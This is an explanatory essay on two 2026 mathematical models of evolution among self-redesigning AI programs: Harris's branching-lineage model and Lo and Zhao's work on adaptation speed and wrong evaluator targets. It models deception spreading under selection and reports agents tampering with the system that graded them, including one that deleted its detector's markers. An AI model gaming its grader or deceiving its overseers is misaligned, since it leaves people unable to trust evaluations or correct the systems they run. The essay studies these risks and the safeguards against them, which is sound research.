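Arguments over Hendrycks's claim that selection will make AI systems selfish rely heavily on comparisons with dogs, crops and viruses. Two papers from 2026 use equations instead. In April, Harris, of University College London's Institute of Neurology, asked which programs come to dominate when programs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. In November, Lo and Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how quickly a population adapts if its members can learn and search for improvements as well as reproduce. Neither model is fitted to data from real systems, so the assumptions need as much attention as the theorems.

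### A tree that only branches

To model AI systems that redesign themselves, Harris arranges programs in a tree that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier point. The number of possible programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage is very unlikely to come across the same program twice. For this reason, Harris thinks standard models of biological evolution don't suit these systems. In those models, mutation can turn one type into another and back again, and the population settles into a stable mixture.

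Each program $m$ has fixed odds $Q_{nm}$ of designing program $n$ when it produces a successor. These odds follow from the program's code, and people can't change them. People control only the fitness $f_m$, which is the amount of computing they give to the program's descendants. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, the amount of program $n$ in the next generation is

$$y_n(t+1)=\sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t)$$

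For example, if a parent has 10 units and a fitness of 2, and it designs program $n$ a quarter of the time, it contributes 5 units of $n$. A program that often crashes before designing anything has a lower fitness.

### Winning through descendants

A program's own fitness matters for only one generation. To measure its long-term success, Harris starts with one unit of program $n$ and lets $Z_n(s)$ be the total amount of its descendants after $s$ generations. The lineage exponent is

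$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

A lineage's long-run growth rate is the factor by which it multiplies per generation in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. We start with one unit of each.

| Generations | A's descendants | B's descendants | B's share |
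|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 44% |
| 6 | 30 | 32 | 51% |
| 20 | 8,867 | 524,288 | 98% |

A's lineage exponent is 1.5 and B's is 2. A's early success gives its lineage a fourfold head start, but B's lineage grows by a third relative to A's in every later generation.

The exponent uses the ordinary average of fitness within a generation, because a lineage's successes can make up for its failures, but the geometric mean across generations, because growth multiplies. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 therefore has an exponent of 2, not 2.5, and would lose to one with a steady 2.2. If every program in a generation fails, the lineage ends.

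A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's exponent includes whatever the descendant's line achieves. In Harris's example, the first program has a fitness of 1 and is equally likely to design a successor with a fitness of 1.5 or 0.5. Fitness then rises or falls by 0.25 at the next step, by 0.125 at the one after, and so on. The fitness of a line that improves at every step approaches 2, while a line that starts with the worse successor can't exceed 1, even if every later step is an improvement. In the long run, the descendants of any program with even one drop in fitness in its history shrink to a negligible share of the population.

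The Huxley-Gödel Machine already puts a similar idea to practical use. As described in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the system adds up the successes and failures of an agent and all its descendants, then picks parents by a random draw that favours lineages with high success rates but gives little-tested ones a chance. An agent that solved 12 of 20 tasks but whose whole lineage solved 45 of 100 would usually lose to one that solved 10 of 20 but whose lineage solved 60 of 100. A lineage's success rate is only an estimate of its prospects, because the exponent itself depends on generations that don't exist yet.

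### Why fitness need not rise

Evolution in this model doesn't have to produce fitter programs. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree in which every program has just one possible successor. There are then no alternatives to select between, so all the change in the Price equation comes from transmission. If each program designs a slightly worse one, fitness can fall towards zero.

A capable system may design worse successors because skill at a task is different from skill at designing successors. Hintze's small language model, for example, passed on only about a third of its knowledge to its child model. A temporary decline can also lead to an improvement, as it did before the EQU function appeared in Avida.

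Harris looks for conditions that would make fitness rise. The weaker one, $\eta$-preservation, requires every program to have a probability of at least $\eta$ of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run average across generations, calculated by multiplying as before, then can't stay below $\eta f^*$, where $f^*$ is the highest fitness that the tree allows. This is a weak guarantee. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $f^*$ is 3, the floor is 0.3, and average fitness may rise and fall for ever.

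The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a chance of at least $\eta$ of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and makes only exact copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to $f^*$, and nearly all of the population ends up with fitness close to $f^*$.

The proof compares growth rates. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $f^*$ is 3, locked programs with a fitness above 2.9 multiply by more than 2.9 per generation and never change. Programs with a fitness of 2.9 or less multiply more slowly. Unlocked programs may have a fitness as high as 3, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies, so the unlocked group multiplies by at most 0.9 × 3, or 2.7. The fit locked programs must therefore take over eventually. The same argument works for any threshold closer to 3.

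The theorem doesn't limit how long "eventually" is, and it could be a long time. A locked program with a fitness of 2.95 gains only 1.7% per generation on one with a fitness of 2.90, so it needs about 40 generations to double its numbers relative to the other.

In Harris's model, locked programs take over and those that can still change become a vanishing share of the population, which anyone hoping for continual progress might not want. Twelve of Hintze's populations similarly stopped mutating because exact copies did better. In Harris's model, however, the few remaining unlocked programs may go on finding better designs, and each new design leaves locked copies.

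In software, a locked copy requires little more than keeping the old file. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive served a similar purpose, and the system hardly improved without it. But an old version keeps its fitness only if the test stays the same. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that face a changing set of mathematical problems, so an unchanged agent's score can fall.

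Without an upper limit on fitness, locking guarantees much less. Suppose each new design is so much more successful than the last that its offspring far outnumber all earlier designs, but 85% of those offspring don't work. Average fitness then keeps reaching new highs, although most of the population may not work at any given moment.

### When deception pays

People want useful programs, but selection in this model depends only on fitness. Harris gives each program a value to people, which its fitness predicts only on average. If this average is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, a population that converges to the highest fitness also converges to the average value of programs at that fitness, which may be good or bad.

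Convergence does not rule out rare disasters, because it describes shares of the population, and even a tiny share of a large population can include some bad programs. If one bad program can cause unlimited harm, the population's expected value may be terrible even if almost every program works well.

Harris models deception by treating fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from misleading the people who decide which programs to run. He assumes the two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With locking and a limit on fitness, the population then converges to the highest reachable value of both.

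For example, if capability can contribute up to 2 to fitness and deception up to 0.5, the greatest possible fitness is 2.5, and a program reaches it only with the maximum of each. A fully capable honest program has a fitness of 2. After ten generations, a deceptive rival with the maximum fitness that started out equally common would outnumber it about nine to one. If deception contributed only 0.02, the rival would need about 460 generations to become a hundred times as common. A smaller contribution slows the spread of deception but doesn't stop it, and the honest program can't make up the difference because its capability is already at the maximum.

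Deception would predictably spread if it increased fitness, but we can't determine from the model whether it does. If people catch and punish deception often enough, it could reduce fitness on average. But the theorem concerns the best reachable strategy, not the average one, so a single form that reliably works is enough for deception to spread if some program eventually designs it. Deception might also use computing that a program needs for its work. In that case, no program could maximise both deception and work performance, and selection would favour the combination with the highest total fitness.

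### Would objective tests help?

Harris tentatively suggests limiting fitness and basing it on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. A program would then gain nothing by impressing people. The Lean agents come close to this. They write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and become parents largely according to how many problems they solve.

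Objective tests don't prevent cheating, as Harris accepts, and the agent that deleted its detector's markers was being scored automatically. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tasks, but an independent investigation found that much of their activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Using objective tests would remove the reward for deceiving people, but agents could still be rewarded for deceiving a grading program.

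Basing fitness only on objective tests would take away a breeder's power to reject an agent for a fault that no test covers, so nothing would select against such faults. If people kept that power, their opinion would affect fitness again, and selection would again favour programs that look well behaved. Proofs can be checked without human judgement because a proof is either valid or not, but there is no comparable test of whether an AI system would treat people well.

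The proposed limit on fitness is easier to arrange, since people could cap the computing that any program's descendants receive. A cap prevents the runaway case in which failures keep filling the population, but it does not limit how much harm one program can do.

### How a lineage should divide its copies

Harris takes each program's design odds as given and doesn't model how successors improve. Lo and Zhao do, but in a much simpler world. In each generation, every member of a population chooses one of two actions. Only one action succeeds, and it is the same one for everyone. Members who chose it leave $m$ copies each, and the rest leave none. In a companion paper, Brennan and colleagues interpret the two actions as completing a task and obeying a rule that conflicts with the task.

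Suppose the first action succeeds in 70% of generations and $m$ is 2. A lineage that splits its members evenly between the two actions loses half of them in every generation and doubles the other half, so its size never changes. If 70% choose the first action, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.4 in a good generation and shrinks to 0.6 of its size in a bad one. Over ten typical generations, seven good and three bad, it grows by a factor of $1.4^7\times0.6^3$, or about 2.3. A lineage in which everyone chooses the first action doubles in every good generation but dies out in the first bad one.

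The best division is always to match the odds. If the first action succeeds with probability $p$ and a share $f$ of the lineage chooses it, the growth that the lineage gives up, compared with the best division, is

$$D(p\,\|\,f)=p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Lo and Zhao call this growth regret. It equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For $p=0.7$ and $f=0.5$,

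$$0.7\ln 1.4+0.3\ln 0.6\approx 0.082$$

so the matching lineage gains about 8.6% per generation on the evenly split one. Moving halfway to the best division, to $f=0.6$, reduces the regret to 0.022. Halving the gap removes about three quarters of the regret, because regret grows roughly with the square of the gap.

An individual copy does better by always choosing the first action, which succeeds 70% of the time, than by matching the odds, which succeeds only 58% of the time. The lineage benefits from variety because otherwise all its members would fail together whenever the first action failed. As Brennan and colleagues note, the best division can change if these conditions are relaxed. If each copy faced its own independent odds, every copy should choose the first action. If all copies shared the same odds but a successful action left three copies and an unsuccessful one left one, 90% of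 copies should choose the first action.

AI systems sometimes fail together, as when a company withdraws a model and removes all its running copies at once. But a model that answers one customer badly usually keeps its other customers, so exact matching is unlikely to be the best policy for most AI systems.

Brennan and colleagues use the model to show how agents that succeed in one environment can fail when it changes. Training that rewards only finished tasks favours agents that always put the task first. If those agents then enter an environment that sometimes rewards only obeying the rule, they die out in the first generation in which it does so. Agents that learn from people's rewards eventually behave as those rewards favour, but later training on tasks alone can reverse this.

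### Three ways to adapt

To compare speeds, Lo and Zhao suppose that the odds suddenly change. A small share of the population already has the best behaviour for the new odds, and everyone else still has the best behaviour for the old ones. The rest of the population can then catch up, or fail to, in three ways:

- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes, and the population adapts only because the well-adapted lineage outgrows the other.
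- In Lamarckian evolution, the maladapted lineage also learns, closing a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the result.
- In agent-directed evolution, the maladapted lineage first generates $n$ variants of its behaviour. Each closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a limit $\rho$. An evaluator picks the best, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

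In the main example, the probability that the first action succeeds changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One member in 10,000 is already well adapted, learning closes 10% of the gap per generation, and one variant can close at most half of the gap. The table gives the average number of generations the population needs to reduce its regret.

| Regret left | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
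|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

With Darwinian evolution, most of the adaptation time passes before the rare lineage becomes common. Because the model has no mutation, the population would never adapt this way if no member had the right behaviour at the start. The other two methods can adapt without such a member.

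In the long run, regret shrinks exponentially under all three, at the rates

$$\kappa_D=2\Delta,\qquad \kappa_L=-2\ln(1-\lambda),\qquad \kappa_A=\kappa_L+2G_n(\rho)$$

where $\Delta$ is the regret of the old behaviour under the new odds and $G_n(\rho)$ is the gain from search. Agent-directed evolution is fastest, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution, as long as

$$\lambda>1-e^{-\Delta}$$

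In the example, learning that closes 7.8% of the gap or less per generation can make adaptation slower in the end than selection alone, because it makes the two lineages more alike and leaves less difference for selection to act on. With learning at 5%, the population would still reach the 1% mark after roughly 45 generations, well before the Darwinian population. The Darwinian population would overtake it only at much lower regret.

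In Lo and Zhao's model, agent-directed evolution beats Lamarckian evolution without any condition, but this result is largely assumed. Every variant moves towards the target, and only the distance is uncertain. Real attempts are much less reliable, as the MATLAB contests and the Darwin Gödel Machine's many broken agents showed. The ranking may well hold for capable designers, but the table's figures shouldn't be read as forecasts.

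### More variants

Generating more variants always speeds up adaptation in this model, with diminishing returns. If one variant can close the whole gap ($\rho=1$), the gain from search is

$$G_n(1)=1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}$$

which is 1 for one variant, 2.9 for ten and 5.2 for a hundred. If a variant can close only part of the gap, the gain can't exceed $-\ln(1-\rho)$. When the limit is one half, this ceiling is 0.69, and a single variant already provides 0.31.

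If only speed matters, adding more variants always helps. Lo and Zhao compare this to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, on which about 10,000 agents worked in parallel. If cost matters too, the best number of variants is often small. When a variant costs a twentieth as much as a round of learning and learning closes 10% of the gap, the cheapest choice is nine variants for $\rho=1$, five for $\rho=0.5$ and three for $\rho=0.2$. On a very hard problem, with $\rho=0.005$, not searching at all is cheapest.

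### Searching for the wrong thing

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator knows which behaviour is best. Lo and Zhao then give it a wrong target, which guides both search and learning, while actual success still determines who reproduces. They prove three things:

1. Measured against the wrong target, the agents improve exactly as fast as they would with a correct one, and more variants make them improve faster.
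2. Their true regret never disappears. It settles at the regret of the wrong target.
3. The population as a whole can still recover, because the lineage that had the right behaviour from the start eventually outgrows the agents.

Suppose the best behaviour is 0.7, the agents start at 0.4 and the evaluator's target is 0.5. The agents' true regret falls from 0.184 to 0.082 and stays there. More search still helps, because the evaluator's target, though wrong, is better than the starting point. If the target were 0.2, their true regret would rise to 0.58, and more search would only make it rise faster. In both cases, the agents would improve steadily as measured by the evaluator.

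Recovery can be very slow. Once the agents have settled at 0.5, a correct lineage that starts as one in 10,000 members of the population takes about 110 generations to reach half of it. If they settle at 0.65, it takes about 1,600. Selection corrects small errors slowly because they reduce fitness only slightly, which also means they do less damage in the meantime.

This recovery depends on real outcomes deciding what reproduces in the model, while the evaluator only guides the search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a test score decided which agents became parents, and the archive contained no lineage known to have the right behaviour. Only the researchers could have corrected an error in the score. AIDE²'s private scores were a partial safeguard, but they came from the same tasks as the public ones, so they wouldn't have revealed a badly chosen goal.

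The model also defines the best behaviour as the one that leaves the most copies. Hendrycks fears that whatever leaves the most copies will be bad for people. Lo and Zhao's theorem can't settle whether he is right, because "true regret" in their model measures lost growth, not harm to anyone. Lo and Zhao recommend independent evaluation and people with the authority to reject changes or halt self-improvement. These safeguards would be needed even if selection worked exactly as the theorem describes.

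### Where real systems differ

The table lists the main assumptions of both models.

| Model | Assumption | Real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | A program's design odds never change | Some agents study other agents' work before designing a successor |
| Harris | Lineages never merge | Developers merge models and reuse code from several sources |
| Harris | A program's fitness never changes | It depends on rivals, tests and prices |
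| Harris | Programs don't communicate or respond to people's behaviour | Agents already communicate |
| Harris | People allocate all the computing | Still mostly true |
| Lo and Zhao | All copies face the same outcome | True of a withdrawn model, but not of most everyday tasks |
| Lo and Zhao | An unsuccessful action leaves no copies | Rarely true |
| Lo and Zhao | Every variant moves towards the evaluator's target | Many changes make things worse |
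| Lo and Zhao | The learning rate, the reach of a variant and the target stay fixed | Some agents can change how they improve themselves |

Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine violates several of Harris's assumptions. When an agent fails a task, the system may show it how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. The agent identifies what the other did differently and adapts the idea to its own code. Comparing failures on different tasks helps locate a fault. If an agent fails a task because it lacks one of the four abilities required, any of the four could be missing. If the same fault also caused a failure on a second task that requires only two of those abilities, the missing ability must be one of those two. On Polyglot, the evolved harness raised the score of one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%.

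In such a system, an agent's odds of designing a given successor depend on which other agents exist. The lineage exponent therefore doesn't capture all of an agent's influence, because an agent whose descendants die out may have contributed a useful method to the lineage that replaced them. Treating the whole archive as one program would restore fixed odds, but it would leave only one lineage, with no others for selection to act on.

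The OpenAI agents that Brennan and colleagues describe exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some helped others without benefiting themselves. Harris suggests that the biological theory of cooperation and conflict could extend his model to such cases.

*Hyperagents* (2026) describes an extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes and applies changes. Harris's model allows for this because each program has its own probabilities of designing other programs. Lo and Zhao's model doesn't, because it keeps the learning rate and search effort constant. If these improved, adaptation would accelerate from one generation to the next, so the constant rates in their formulas would be too low and a wrong target would cause harm sooner.

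The deception result probably depends least on these details, because selection favours any inherited trait that leads to more copies, whether or not lineages merge or agents learn from one another. Convergence to the highest fitness depends more on them, since a locked copy that is excellent today may become mediocre when its rivals or tests change. Recovery from a wrong target also depends more on them, since it requires a lineage that still behaves correctly and that nobody has deleted for its poor scores.
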